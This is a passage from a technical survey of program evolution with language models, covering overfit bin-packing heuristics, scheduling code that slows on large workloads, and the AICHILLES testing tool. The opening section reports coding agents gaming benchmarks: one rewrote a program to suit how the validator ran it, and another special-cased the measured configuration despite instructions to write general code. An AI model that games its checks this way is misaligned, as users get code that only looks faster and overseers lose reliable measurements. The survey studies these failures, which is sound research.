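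Most cases fall between these two. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) had seven combinations of a language model and a coding tool speed up 12 deliberately slow programs. A few combinations produced speed-ups far larger than any that survived checking. In one representative case, the agent left the test code alone, worked out how the validator ran the program, and rewrote the program to suit that process. Cui and colleagues compare this with the accepted practice of recording how software runs and optimising for the pattern. They would count a gain only if it survives when the measured inputs are replaced with equivalent ones, but they concede that tuning for one fixed workload can be sound engineering if the user has no other.

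By that standard, the sumcheck program fails, because d = 3 was within the task and the description asked for general code. The description also forbade hard-coding configuration values. The program follows that rule literally, since it reads d from its input at run time, but it then branches on the value. A person who did this after being asked for general code would probably be accused of missing the point, though not necessarily of dishonesty, since a note explained the branch. The search loop used only the score, not the note.

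The evidence for intent is even weaker in other cases. Gemini gained nothing from its wrong constant, a mistake that no measurement could have corrected. Opus's carry-less routine was a reasonable improvement for the conditions described in the feedback.

Selection by score can also penalise a program for handling configurations that the search doesn't measure. On the sampling task where Opus's program gave wrong answers at d = 24, GPT-5.5 wrote fast versions for d = 8, 16, 24 and 32 and a general version for everything else, although the search never measured 24. Its program was 18.6 times as fast as the starting one on the held-out case. On the configurations the search did measure, its speed-up was 7.19, against 10.6 for Opus's program, a difference Gallego attributes to the extra versions. If both programs had been candidates in one search, selection would have kept Opus's.

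Models may also differ in how readily they look for shortcuts. Cui and colleagues saw shortcuts most often in set-ups that used GPT-5.5. On one task, a set-up using Kimi K2.6 found the same shortcut as a GPT-5.5 set-up. They found none in the runs they examined from GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. They inspected only a limited number of runs and do not present these observations as rates.

It is unclear whether clearer instructions would help. Gallego concludes, based mainly on the sumcheck program, that forbidding such behaviour in the prompt doesn't work, but did not compare runs with and without an explicit ban on special treatment of the measured cases. Cui and colleagues discarded the results that relied on shortcuts and reran those tasks with a stricter description, which usually produced a valid result. They also tightened the checks, so the improvement may have come from those instead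 of the new wording.

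## Bin packing: heuristics fitted to one distribution of items

Gallego's GPU programs lost their speed when one setting changed. A packing rule can also lose its advantage when the items that arrive are larger or smaller than the ones it evolved on, even if every setting stays the same.

Bin packing is the task of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must be placed permanently in a bin before the next one appears. A typical use is assigning jobs to machines in a cluster. No rule can guarantee the best packing without knowing which items are still to come, so people use heuristics, which are quick rules that usually give good packings.

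First Fit keeps the bins in the order it opened them and puts each item in the first one with enough room. Best Fit puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. Suppose an item of size 50 arrives and there are two open bins, the first with 90 units free and the second with 60. First Fit uses the first bin, and Best Fit uses the second. Both rules open a new bin only if the item fits in no open bin.

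A programmer can write either rule as a priority function, which scores every bin with enough room, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. Best Fit gives higher scores to bins with less free space. In FunSearch, a skeleton program does the packing, and the search changes only the priority function, starting from Best Fit.

The function receives the size of the current item and the free space in each bin. FunSearch's published heuristics keep no record of earlier items, and an online rule has no access to later ones. Any information such a heuristic uses about upcoming sizes must therefore be built into its code, in a constant or in the form of a formula.

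### What FunSearch and EoH evolved

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports two searches. In the first, item sizes were whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely, and each bin held 150. FunSearch evolved a heuristic on generated instances with as many items as those in OR1, the smallest of four public datasets. The training set had 20 instances of 120 items each, according to *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025). Romera-Paredes and colleagues then tested the heuristic on OR1 to OR4, which have the same range of sizes but increasing numbers of items.

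The second search used bins of capacity 100 and item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, whose hump-shaped curve resembles the distribution of job sizes in many real scheduling problems. The average item size was about 40, and roughly one item in 12 was smaller than 20. FunSearch trained on instances of 5,000 items.

The table shows excess bins, the percentage by which the number of bins a heuristic used exceeded a lower bound on the number any packing would need, even one planned with all the items known in advance.

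| Test instances | First Fit | Best Fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

On 5,000 Weibull items, reducing the excess from 3.98% to 0.68% saves about 3.2% of the bins. FunSearch also beat Best Fit in all ten separate Weibull runs, with an average excess of 0.44% on streams of 10,000 items, so the gain didn't depend on one lucky search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues left out any heuristic whose code used the number of bins, because it would have had trouble with streams of a different length.

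*Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) introduced EoH, a system in which GPT-3.5 writes each heuristic as code with a short description in plain English, and the search evolves both. EoH trained on five Weibull instances of 5,000 items with bin capacity 100. It needed about 2,000 model calls, compared with roughly a million for FunSearch.

EoH's search score was the lower bound on the number of bins divided by the number used. The score rose from 0.962 to 0.993, so excess bins fell from about 4% to 0.7%. On five new instances of the same size, the excess was 0.80%. Overfitting to the five training instances therefore added about 0.1 percentage points to the excess, while the lead over Best Fit was more than three points.

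Liu and colleagues also varied the number of items and the bin capacity. EoH normally uses five types of prompt, and they ran versions with only one or two.

| Items and bin capacity | Best Fit | FunSearch | EoH | EoH, two prompt types | EoH, one prompt type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 100 | 4.87% | 3.78% | 2.24% | 4.28% | 4.13% |
| 5,000 items, 100 | 4.08% | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.97% | 0.99% |
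| 10,000 items, 100 | 4.09% | 0.33% | 0.61% | 0.56% | 0.60% |
| 1,000 items, 500 | 4.50% | 6.75% | 2.13% | 5.86% | 58.17% |
| 5,000 items, 500 | 3.91% | 1.47% | 0.78% | 1.36% | 55.48% |
| 10,000 items, 500 | 3.95% | 0.74% | 0.61% | 0.73% | 54.79% |

In the last two columns, the two reduced versions were almost equal under the conditions of the search (5,000 items and a capacity of 100), using 0.97% and 0.99% more bins than the lower bound. With a capacity of 500, one used about 1% more and the other 55% more. Scoring programs only at capacity 100 would not have revealed this difference.

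FunSearch's percentage excess shrinks as the stream gets longer because its heuristic uses a roughly constant number of extra bins. With an average item of 40, a stream of 1,000 items needs at least about 400 bins, so an excess of 3.78% is about 15 bins. The surplus is about 13 bins for 10,000 items and 12 for 100,000. Best Fit's surplus grows with the stream, from about 20 bins for 1,000 items to over 1,500 for 100,000. The evolved heuristic therefore does better than Best Fit on long streams but worse on short enough ones.

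### One placement by hand

The heuristic that FunSearch evolved for item sizes from 20 to 100 uses a list of conditions to score each bin by the gap the item would leave in it. A gap of 2 or less scores 4, a gap of 3 scores 3, a gap of 4 or 5 scores 2, and a gap of 6 or 7 scores 1. Gaps from 8 to 21 score between 0.9 and 0.98, and anything larger scores 0.99. If several bins tie for the highest score, the item goes to the first of them.

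An empty bin is always available and leaves a large gap with these items, so at least one bin always scores 0.99 or more. The heuristic therefore never leaves a gap of 8 to 21. It either fills a bin almost completely or leaves room for another item.

Suppose bin A has 65 units free, bin B has 75 free, and an item of 50 arrives. Best Fit puts it in A, leaving 15 units free. The evolved heuristic scores A at 0.97 and B at 0.99, so it puts the item in B, leaving 25. No item in this distribution is smaller than 20, so the 15 units in A would have stayed empty, while an item of 20 to 25 can still fit in B.

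An item of 60 then arrives, followed by one of 22. After Best Fit's choice, A has 15 free and B has 75. The 60 goes into B, which leaves 15 free in each bin, too little for the 22, so a third bin is needed. After the evolved heuristic's choice, A has 65 free and B has 25. The 60 goes into A and leaves 5, and the 22 goes into B and leaves 3. Two bins are enough, with 8 of their 300 units unused.

The evolved heuristic's advantage depends on the absence of small items. If an item of 15 could arrive, it would fill Best Fit's gap exactly. If every item has size 10, Best Fit puts 15 in each bin and wastes no space. The evolved heuristic stops at 12, because a thirteenth would leave a gap of 20, which scores 0.98, while a new bin scores 0.99. It leaves 30 units free in every bin, so it uses 125 bins for 1,500 items, while Best Fit uses 100.

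The evaluator measured correctly, and the heuristic did as well on fresh instances from the training distribution as its training suggested. In the first section's sum, the loss is all in V(D) − V(U), the effect of distribution shift. The result is a specialist heuristic, which does well on one class of inputs and badly on others.

The language model probably contributed little to this choice of threshold. *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024), a review of FunSearch, points out that FunSearch does not tell the model what the whole program is for. The published function does have a short description that mentions items and bins, but it gives no range of sizes. The threshold just above 20 presumably survived because programs with it scored better.

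### Twelve other datasets

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested ten heuristics on 12 datasets with 6,064 instances in total and bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. Most of the datasets were meant for offline packing, where item order doesn't matter, so Sim and colleagues shuffled the items.

People designed five of the heuristics: First Fit, Best Fit, Next Fit (which keeps only one bin open), Worst Fit (which uses the emptiest open bin) and Almost Worst Fit (which tries the second emptiest first). The other five were evolved, three of them by FunSearch: the uniform heuristic described above, a shorter one trained on the same kind of items, and the Weibull heuristic. The remaining two were EoH's heuristic and one from EoC, a version of EoH that evolves code without the English descriptions.

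Best Fit came first overall and was best or joint best on 10 of the 12 datasets. FunSearch's Weibull heuristic came last on every dataset, including the only one with Weibull-distributed items, whose parameters differ from those the heuristic was trained on. Its average excess was 113.21%, meaning more than twice as many bins as the lower bound, against 5.85% for Best Fit. Sim and colleagues describe the ranking as a sum over datasets, but these figures must be averages, because Best Fit's excess on one dataset alone was 9.6%.

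The analysis by Herrmann and Pallez suggests that the Weibull heuristic did so badly because it depends heavily on items that fill a bin exactly. Exact fits are common when sizes are whole numbers and the capacity is 100, but hardly ever occur when the capacity is 10,000.

FunSearch's uniform heuristic came second, although it was not the outright winner on any dataset. Its code suggests that it probably did well because its special rule seldom applied, so the result may not show that an evolved heuristic can generalise. The rule uses fixed cut-offs of 7 and 21, but in nine of the 12 datasets every bin holds at least 1,000, so gaps of 21 or less are rare. Almost every choice therefore scores 0.99, the item goes to the first bin with room, and the heuristic becomes nearly the same as First Fit.

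Some of the evolved heuristics also did well on other datasets. FunSearch's shorter heuristic won outright on a dataset with capacities of 100 to 150, close to its training conditions, though it ranked low overall. EoC's heuristic came fourth overall and was best on the Weibull dataset. It also matched or beat all the others on half the instances of a typical dataset, compared with 18% for First Fit and 92% for Best Fit. Liu and colleagues had found EoC much worse than EoH. Sim and colleagues found the opposite and do not explain why.

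Sim and colleagues also tried to improve the constants in the evolved heuristics. They used *irace*, an automatic parameter tuner, with 5,000 evaluations per heuristic on five instances from that heuristic's training distribution. For EoC, which has only two constants, they tried every combination in a small range and found nothing better. Over the whole suite, tuning improved FunSearch's Weibull heuristic by 0.88% and its shorter uniform heuristic by 0.63%, but made its main uniform heuristic 2.5% worse and EoH's heuristic 1.01% worse.

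Tuning made the main uniform heuristic worse even on uniform items. Its excess on OR4 rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, above Best Fit's 4.94%. The tuner may have overfitted the heuristic's 20 constants to the five tuning instances, or it may have failed to find settings as good as FunSearch's.

Sim and colleagues conclude that these heuristics are so specialised that no amount of tuning can help. The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, because each heuristic was tuned on the distribution it already suited. The results showed that the constants were hard to improve there, but the experiment did not test whether new constants would adapt a heuristic to a different distribution.

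### Instances that each heuristic wins

In another test, Sim and colleagues evolved the problems instead of the heuristics. They drew item sizes uniformly between 20 and 100 and rearranged the order of the items until one chosen heuristic used fewer bins than all the others. They found no such instances for Next Fit but made 100 for each of the other nine heuristics, so a small set of test instances can favour almost any rule.

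They then ran each heuristic on the 800 instances built for the other eight and counted how often it came within 1% of the winner. The last column gives the same measure for the 12 independent datasets.

| Heuristic | Within 1%, evolved instances | Within 2%, evolved instances | Within 1%, independent datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 12% | 53% | 40% |
| FunSearch, main uniform | 20% | 77% | 30% |
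| FunSearch, shorter uniform | 28% | 78% | 27% |
| EoC | 10% | 45% | 13% |
| EoH | 1% | 5% | 1.3% |
| FunSearch, Weibull | 0% | 0% | 0.07% |

FunSearch's two uniform heuristics beat Best Fit on the evolved instances, whose item sizes come from the range the heuristics were trained on, but lose to it on the independent datasets. The items in the evolved instances were in an unusual order because the search had arranged them to suit other heuristics. The two heuristics can therefore handle unfamiliar sequences of familiar sizes, but they have more trouble with unfamiliar sizes.

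### A rule with two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez wanted to know why the evolved heuristics beat Best Fit. The uniform heuristic was the easiest to analyse. They found that five of its 11 branches never affect a decision, and they replaced the rest with a simpler rule. If an item would leave less than 7 units in some bin, the rule uses Best Fit among such bins. Otherwise, it uses First Fit among the bins where more than 21 would remain. The rule used the same number of bins as the original on 68.8% of 1,000 test instances, and the two never differed by more than one bin.

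FunSearch's Weibull heuristic took much more work to interpret. It calculates a score for each bin from the item size, the free space and the capacity, reverses the sign unless the item fits exactly, and then subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. Herrmann and Pallez could not work out the effect of the last step from the code, so they ran the heuristic beside Worst Fit on 50,000 items and compared every decision. When Worst Fit would have left less than about 20 units free in a bin, the evolved heuristic usually opened a new bin.

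They summarised the heuristic as using an exact fit if there is one, otherwise the emptiest bin that would keep more than 20 units free, and otherwise a new bin. The heuristic departs noticeably from this approximation.

Both heuristics thus avoid gaps that are too large to ignore and too small to fill. Herrmann and Pallez turned this into a general rule with two thresholds, a and b:

1. If the item would leave at most a units free in some bin, put it in the fullest such bin.
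2. Otherwise, put it in a bin where at least b units would remain, chosen by First Fit, Best Fit or Worst Fit.
3. If no open bin qualifies, open a new one.

Of the many threshold pairs tried on each distribution, a = 5 and b = 24 worked best for sizes from 20 to 100, with First Fit in the second step. The value of b is slightly above the smallest item size because a gap of 20 to 23 fits at most 4 of the 81 possible sizes. This version used 2.71% fewer bins than Best Fit and 0.71% fewer than FunSearch's heuristic. For the Weibull items, a = 1 and b = 21 with Worst Fit used 3.39% fewer bins than Best Fit, 0.12% fewer than FunSearch's heuristic and 0.15% fewer than EoH's.

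All the experiments, including the search for thresholds, took a few minutes on a laptop. Herrmann and Pallez also tried other uniform and Weibull distributions. With new thresholds for each, their rule outperformed both the standard and the evolved heuristics on every distribution they tested. On one Weibull distribution with larger items, FunSearch's Weibull heuristic did so badly that they left it off the graph.

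The simple rule's thresholds seem to have been chosen on the same 1,000 instances used to report the results, which would inflate its lead slightly. With only two thresholds and so many instances, the inflation should be very small, but a lead of 0.12% is also small. It is safer to conclude that the rule matches the evolved Weibull heuristics than that it beats them. Its 0.71% lead on uniform items is more convincing.

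The comparison with the evolved heuristics on new distributions is also uneven, because they kept their old constants while the simple rule got new ones. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that their rule is just as specialised when its thresholds are fixed, but users can easily adapt it. It also has a safe setting, because if a is as large as the bin capacity, the first step covers every bin and the rule becomes Best Fit.

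With fixed thresholds, the rule has the same two weaknesses as the heuristics it replaces. One is that it does poorly on short streams, because it keeps bins partly empty for items that may come later and wastes that space if the stream ends first. With item sizes from 20 to 100, Best Fit beat FunSearch's heuristic on average when the stream had fewer than 90 items. The Weibull heuristic lost to Best Fit by more on short streams, while the two-threshold rule needed fewer items to reach its full advantage.

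The rule's other weakness is a stream of small items. Herrmann and Pallez calculate that if the items are smaller than b and fill each bin only up to c − b, where c is the capacity, the rule uses c/(c − b) times the minimum number of bins. With a capacity of 150 and b = 24, that is 19% more than necessary. For items of size 10 the excess is 25%, because they can't fill a bin to exactly 126.

### Readable code that is hard to predict

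Romera-Paredes and colleagues presented readable code as an advantage of FunSearch because a person can study a program more easily than a long list of numbers. Herrmann and Pallez apply a stricter test from earlier work on machine learning, under which a method is interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". They ask whether someone reading the heuristics could have predicted that they would beat Best Fit. They consider the uniform heuristic's behaviour relatively easy to interpret, but conclude that a reader could not have made this prediction for FunSearch's Weibull heuristic or EoH's.

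Anyone who knows Python can follow each of the four lines of arithmetic in FunSearch's Weibull heuristic, but the threshold of about 20 that governs its behaviour appears nowhere in the code. Herrmann and Pallez found the threshold by watching the program run, as they would have with a program whose code they could not see.

EoH's heuristic is similar. Its score combines an exponential, a square root and a bonus for bins whose free space is more than four times the item's size. For an item of 50 and a bin capacity of 100, an exact fit scores 29.7, a bin that would have 1 unit left scores 6.8, one that would have 3 left scores 2.1, and one that would have 25 left scores 3.6. An empty bin scores 3.8. The heuristic therefore opens a new bin unless the item fits almost exactly, but this is hard to see without calculating the scores.

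The supplement to the FunSearch paper includes a third kind of code, a short formula with a logarithm that also beats Best Fit on the OR datasets. For an item of 50 and a capacity of 150, the formula accepts gaps of up to 10, avoids gaps of 11 to 25 and accepts larger ones. This is the same two-threshold pattern as in the long list of conditions, although the formula contains no explicit thresholds on the gap.

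Herrmann and Pallez perhaps understate what readable code achieved. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already noticed that several heuristics use the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight, and explained that this avoids small gaps that are unlikely to be filled. The two-threshold rule is a precise version of that observation. In the same project, they found a symmetry by reading an evolved program for a problem related to cap sets, and it led to better results.

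For a user deciding whether to trust a heuristic, predicting where it will fail matters more than predicting that it will beat Best Fit. The code of the uniform heuristic helps with this. A reader who sees that it never leaves a gap of 8 to 21, and knows that the smallest training item was 20, can guess that it will perform poorly on smaller items. A reader can't guess the limits of the other formulas from their code and would have to find them by testing.

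### When a specialist is worth having

A heuristic that suits one workload is useful if the workload stays the same. Romera-Paredes and colleagues expect automatically tailored algorithms to become common practice, and Herrmann and Pallez agree that they can help in specific settings. A company that packs the same range of products every day need not care how its rule would handle items of size 10 if it never packs any. A saving of 2% to 3% on a large cluster could be worth a lot of money.

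The stability matters because the possible loss is much larger than the gain. On streams of about 500 items with sizes from 20 to 100, FunSearch's uniform heuristic uses about 2% fewer bins than Best Fit. On a stream of only size-10 items, it uses 25% more bins than Best Fit. If a company packs the two kinds of stream separately, the saving disappears once the size-10 items account for about 7% of the bins Best Fit would use.

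Sim and colleagues also argue that a narrow gain has to justify the cost of the search. They cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment. It covered two million programs on a different problem, and later systems need far fewer. *X-evolve* (2025) reports results comparable to FunSearch's on the same bin packing benchmarks with about 100 model calls. Cost is therefore a weaker objection than it was, though the user still has to pay for testing.

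A heuristic can also adapt to the items that arrive. The best bin packing heuristic in *TIDE* (2026), another system that evolves heuristics, maintains an estimate of the smallest item and penalises gaps smaller than that estimate. A small item lowers the estimate at once, and later large items gradually raise it again. This heuristic should cope better with the arrival of small items than one with a fixed cut-off of 21, though its estimate could rise too far if small items are rare. Other researchers instead train on a wider range of instances.

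The simple rule is a strong alternative wherever the user can describe the workload or has a sample of it, since tuning its two thresholds takes only a few minutes of computing. But it is unclear whether anyone would have found the rule without the evolved heuristics. Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing a better solution existed, which researchers usually don't, may have helped them. They also learned which kind of rule to tune by studying the evolved programs, and the few minutes don't include that time.

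The idea is simple, since anyone who knows that no item is smaller than 20 can see that a gap of 15 is useless. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier work on online packing with these two distributions, although Romera-Paredes and colleagues call them well studied. Herrmann and Pallez suggest that nobody had thought the question important, or that someone had solved it and considered the answer too minor to publish. Best Fit may also have been an easy baseline to beat. Davis could not determine whether it was the state of the art, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention older evolved heuristics that beat it by remembering earlier items.

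We can't tell from the published work what people would have found on their own. A fairer comparison would have given a specialist the same training instances and a few days to work on them, before anyone had seen an evolved program. Any test of an evolved heuristic should at least include a simple rule tuned on the same instances. The original comparison did neither, and its baselines, First Fit and Best Fit, have no constants to tune. Part of FunSearch's lead over them therefore came from information about the distribution, and the two-threshold rule shows that this advantage was available without a language model.

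## Scheduling and placement code on new workloads

A packing rule applied to unfamiliar items may waste space, but it still returns a valid packing about as quickly as before. Code that schedules jobs or places data in a computer system can fail in other ways. The system runs this code while it works, so a better schedule is of little use if the code takes too long to produce it, uses up memory that the jobs need, or crashes.

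Evaluators often leave a program's own running time out of the score or give it little weight. In the transaction scheduling task that Cheng and colleagues used, the simulator counts one unit of time for each database operation and none for the time the scheduler takes to choose the order. In another of their tasks, LLM-SQL, a program reorders the rows and columns of a table so that a language model reading it row by row can reuse more of its earlier work. The score is 0.95 times the share of text reused, plus 0.05/(1 + t), where t is the program's running time. If t is in seconds, a program that slows from 1 second to 9 loses 0.02 points, which it can offset by reusing another 2.1% of the text.

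Even a score that includes running time measures it only at the sizes used in the search. Each recorded workload in the transaction task has 500 transactions. On 5,000 transactions, a program takes 10 times as long if its running time is proportional to the number of transactions, and 100 times as long if it is proportional to the square of that number. A single measurement at 500 isn't enough to distinguish these cases. In the first section's terms, leaving running time out of the score is evaluator error, while the growth in running time beyond the sizes used in the search is distribution shift.

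### From 45 lines to 456

The Prism model-placement task shows both problems. *AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the task's human-written placement rule with two evolved ones, one from OpenEvolve and the other from Engram, a system in which successive agents pass on their code and notes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the code for both evolved rules.

Each GPU has to hold its models and a cache of the text they are processing. A model's demand is its request rate divided by the response time it must meet. The pressure on a GPU is the total demand of its models divided by the memory left for the cache. The score is the inverse of the highest pressure on any GPU, averaged over the test cases, so higher is better.

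The original 45-line rule sorts the models by demand and puts each one on the GPU with the lowest current pressure among those with room for it. For M models and G GPUs, it checks each GPU once per model, which takes MG steps.

OpenEvolve's rule has 66 lines. For each GPU, it calculates the pressure with the new model added and applies a penalty if that GPU would then have the highest pressure. This check compares each candidate GPU with all the others, which raises the total for M models and G GPUs from about MG steps to about MG². With 100 models, that is an increase from 1,000 steps to 10,000 on 10 GPUs, and from 20,000 to 4 million on 200 GPUs.

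That extra computation was avoidable. For each GPU, the highest pressure among the others is the highest overall, or the second highest if that GPU is itself the worst. A program could find these two numbers once per model and make the same choices in about MG steps. A search that timed its candidate programs on large clusters would probably have favoured such a version, but the Prism score doesn't include running time.

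Engram's 456-line program combines many orderings of the models with several placement rules. After each attempt, it runs up to 25 rounds of trial swaps between every pair of GPUs and recalculates the worst pressure each time. The number of pairs grows from 45 with 10 GPUs to 19,900 with 200.

The delay matters because the cluster needs a new placement whenever request rates shift or models are added or removed. Until the new one is ready, the cluster runs on a placement that suits the old demand.

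### Worse placements on other workloads

Both evolved rules scored higher than the original on the benchmark, but either can place models worse on other workloads.

OpenEvolve's rule sorts models by demand multiplied by size, so it places small, busy models late. In a hypothetical example with two 100 GB GPUs, model A takes 5 GB and has a demand of 4, while models B and C each take 20 GB and have a demand of 2.

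The original rule places A first, on GPU 1. It then puts B on the empty GPU 2 and adds C to GPU 2 as well, because the pressure there is 2/80 = 0.025, compared with 4/95 = 0.042 on GPU 1. The worst pressure is 4/60 = 0.067, for a score of 15. The evolved rule places B and C first, one on each GPU, so A has to share a GPU with one of them. The worst pressure is then 6/75 = 0.08, for a score of 12.5.

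Engram's program can get stuck because it accepts a swap only if the worst pressure falls immediately. If two GPUs tie for the worst pressure, a swap with a lightly loaded GPU could relieve either one but would not lower the maximum. The program therefore rejects both swaps, although making both would help. It may then return a worse placement than the original rule would have found, because it builds its starting placements with different rules.

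Either program could have avoided this by also running the original rule and returning whichever placement had the lower worst pressure. The original rule takes only MG steps, and the program can calculate the pressure before it moves any model. But if the original rule never produced the better placement on the search instances, this safeguard would not have raised the score, so selection would not have favored it. An online packing rule can't use the same safeguard, because the better choice depends on items that have not yet arrived.

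### The original program as the reference

Zhou and colleagues found these problems by reading the code, then built a tool, AICHILLES, to search for such workloads automatically. A schedule is hard to judge by itself because the best possible one is usually unknown, and a poor result may only mean that the workload was difficult. AICHILLES therefore compares the original and evolved programs on the same workload. The original doesn't have to be good, since it only shows what the user would have had without the change.

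| Type of weakness | Condition on some valid workload |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The evolved program fails and the original does not |
| Time | The evolved program takes more than a chosen multiple of the original's time |
| Memory | Its peak memory use is more than a chosen multiple of the original's |
| Quality | Its result scores lower than the original's |

The search has four steps:

1. AICHILLES works out which workloads are valid. Ordinary code lists the constants and default values in the evaluator, and a language model proposes a range for each setting and rules that connect them, such as that every model must fit on one GPU. AICHILLES then tries the generated workloads on the original program and revises the ranges if it fails. When Zhou and colleagues asked a language model to do the whole step, it listed different settings in different trials.
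2. Four agents search separately, one for each type of weakness, by altering workloads to widen the gap between the programs. A single agent tended to find one crash and then produce variations of it.
3. AICHILLES records how often each line of the evolved program runs and skips workloads that repeat a familiar pattern. The counts matter because a slowdown often comes from a loop that runs far more often, without any new part of the code being used.
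4. It groups the workloads in which the same function dominates the run and counts each group as one weakness. A language model explains the cause, but the measurements decide whether there is a weakness.

This design can't reveal a fault that both programs share. If the original also crashes on large clusters, for example, AICHILLES will treat those clusters as invalid.

### Forty-nine weaknesses in 30 programs

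Zhou and colleagues applied AICHILLES to five tasks: Prism, transaction scheduling, Cloudcast, LLM-SQL and expert placement. For each task, they ran OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram with both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and tested the highest-scoring program from each combination. In these 30 programs, AICHILLES found 25 weaknesses in time, 11 in memory, 7 in correctness and 6 in quality. All six Prism programs had at least one weakness.

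One of the crashes was in an expert placement program that AdaEvolve evolved with Opus. The original adds copies of experts one at a time, always choosing the expert with the highest load per copy. The evolved program saves time by adding up to 20 copies at once, one for each of the 20 busiest experts. On a workload with 8 experts and 288 places, its list of the busiest experts has only 8 entries, and the program crashes when it tries to read a ninth. An average of 36 copies per expert is unusual, but the original program handles it.

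The same shortcut can unbalance the load without causing a crash. Suppose four experts have loads of 100, 20, 15 and 10, with one copy each and room for three more copies. The original program gives all three to the first expert, so each of its copies carries a load of 25. Assigning them in one batch gives one to each of the three busiest experts, so each copy of the first expert carries 50. Zhou and colleagues found that the evolved program fell further behind the original as the number of experts and layers grew.

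Time and memory grew most in transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve's program with GPT-5 had five time weaknesses and four memory weaknesses. It stores every partial schedule it examines, while the original keeps only the schedule it is building. For a single schedule of 500 transactions, the partial schedules have 125,250 entries in total, and for 5,000 transactions they have about 12.5 million. The evolved program also limits trial changes, but the count restarts after every improvement.

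Zhou and colleagues compared AICHILLES with a single language-model agent and three kinds of automated testing: random workloads, repeated changes to the most promising workloads (mutational fuzzing), and a library that looks for violations of a stated property. Each method had six hours and used the settings that AICHILLES had extracted. AICHILLES found 12 time weaknesses in the transaction programs, while no other method found more than three on any task. The other methods came closest to AICHILLES on crashes, but none found a quality weakness. On Prism, AICHILLES was also fairly cheap, at about $9 in model fees, and used 2.4 hours of processor time, compared with about six hours for each automated tester. The comparison probably favours AICHILLES a little, because it looks for workloads that run different lines of code, and the count of distinct weaknesses also depends on which lines run.

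### Feeding the weaknesses back into the search

Zhou and colleagues then tried to prevent the weaknesses in AdaEvolve with Opus 4.6. First, they added a warning about all four types to the prompt. Next, they ran AICHILLES on every candidate for 100 search steps, gave any candidate with a weakness a score of −100, and showed the model the workload that had exposed it. The table shows each final program's improvement over the human-written program on the original benchmark, calculated from their scores.

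| Task | Ordinary search | Warning in the prompt | AICHILLES in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prism | 20% | 11% | 0% |
| Transaction scheduling | 50% | 17% | 4% |
| LLM-SQL | 5.5% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| Expert placement | 12% | 9% | 21% |
| Cloudcast | −0.1% | −0.1% | −0.1% |

Despite the warning, each of the five programs still had at least one weakness. The expert placement program had a running-time weakness, even though running time is part of that task's score. When AICHILLES was in the loop, it found no weaknesses in any of the final programs.

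The gains disappeared on Prism and nearly disappeared on transaction scheduling, but the gain grew on expert placement. The final Prism score is identical to the original program's, so the search may have returned that program unchanged. Zhou and colleagues report one score per setting without repeats, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The expert placement score also depends on the machine's speed.

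The clean result is weaker evidence than it looks, because AICHILLES was part of the evaluator during the search and was also used to check the outcome. Selection could therefore favour programs whose weaknesses AICHILLES missed. Testing with a different tool, or on workloads recorded later, would have been more independent.

It is also unclear how much of the lost gain matters to users. After Zhou and colleagues told the developers of AdaEvolve and Engram about the weaknesses, the developers acknowledged that a stronger search may exploit a score-only evaluator more aggressively. This suggests that some of the gain was never useful. But a program could be 20% better on every workload an operator runs and still fail this test because of a workload irrelevant to that operator.

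### How often a user would meet these workloads

AICHILLES shows that bad workloads exist, but not how common they are. Its agents searched for them within ranges that a language model had judged valid, rather than sampling workloads from real use.

Of the 49 weaknesses, 36 are increases in time or memory beyond a chosen multiple, and Zhou and colleagues do not give the multiples they used. If an evolved rule takes about G times as many steps as the original on a cluster of G GPUs, the slowdown will exceed any multiple once the cluster is large enough, so whether it counts as a weakness depends on how large a cluster the ranges allow. How much the slowdown matters depends on the deadline. If each step took a microsecond, OpenEvolve's Prism rule would need 4 seconds for 100 models and 200 GPUs, and the original 0.02 seconds. An operator who updates the placement every few seconds couldn't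 use the evolved rule, but one who updates it every hour would hardly notice the difference.

In transaction scheduling, the scores suggest that Zhou and colleagues used the offline version, which leaves more time for planning. Cheng and colleagues had reported that their winning scheduler for that version takes time proportional to the square of the number of transactions, so some slowdown is a known tradeoff for a better schedule.

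Crashes don't depend on a threshold, but the project's web page, *AIChilles Risk Discovery* (2026), counts timeouts as correctness failures, so some of the seven may be slowdowns too.

The six quality weaknesses show only that some evolved programs are not better on every workload. Sim and colleagues could build packing instances that favoured almost any of their ten heuristics, including poor ones, so a search for workloads on which the evolved programs win would presumably succeed too. Random testing found no quality weakness in six hours, which suggests that workloads exposing one are uncommon within the ranges. The evidence on quality is also inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues report in a case study that Engram's Prism program places models worse on some workloads, but their main results list no quality weakness for any Engram program.

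Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, measured how often evolved rules perform worse than the original rule on real workloads. They used Engram with Claude Opus 5 to evolve rules for admitting requests to a GPU that processes them in limited-size batches. Requests arrive one at a time, and the rule must accept or reject each without knowing how many will follow. A request's value is proportional to its length in tokens. The original rule, used as the baseline, accepts requests in order of arrival until the batch is full. The search used two days of requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the test used five later days.

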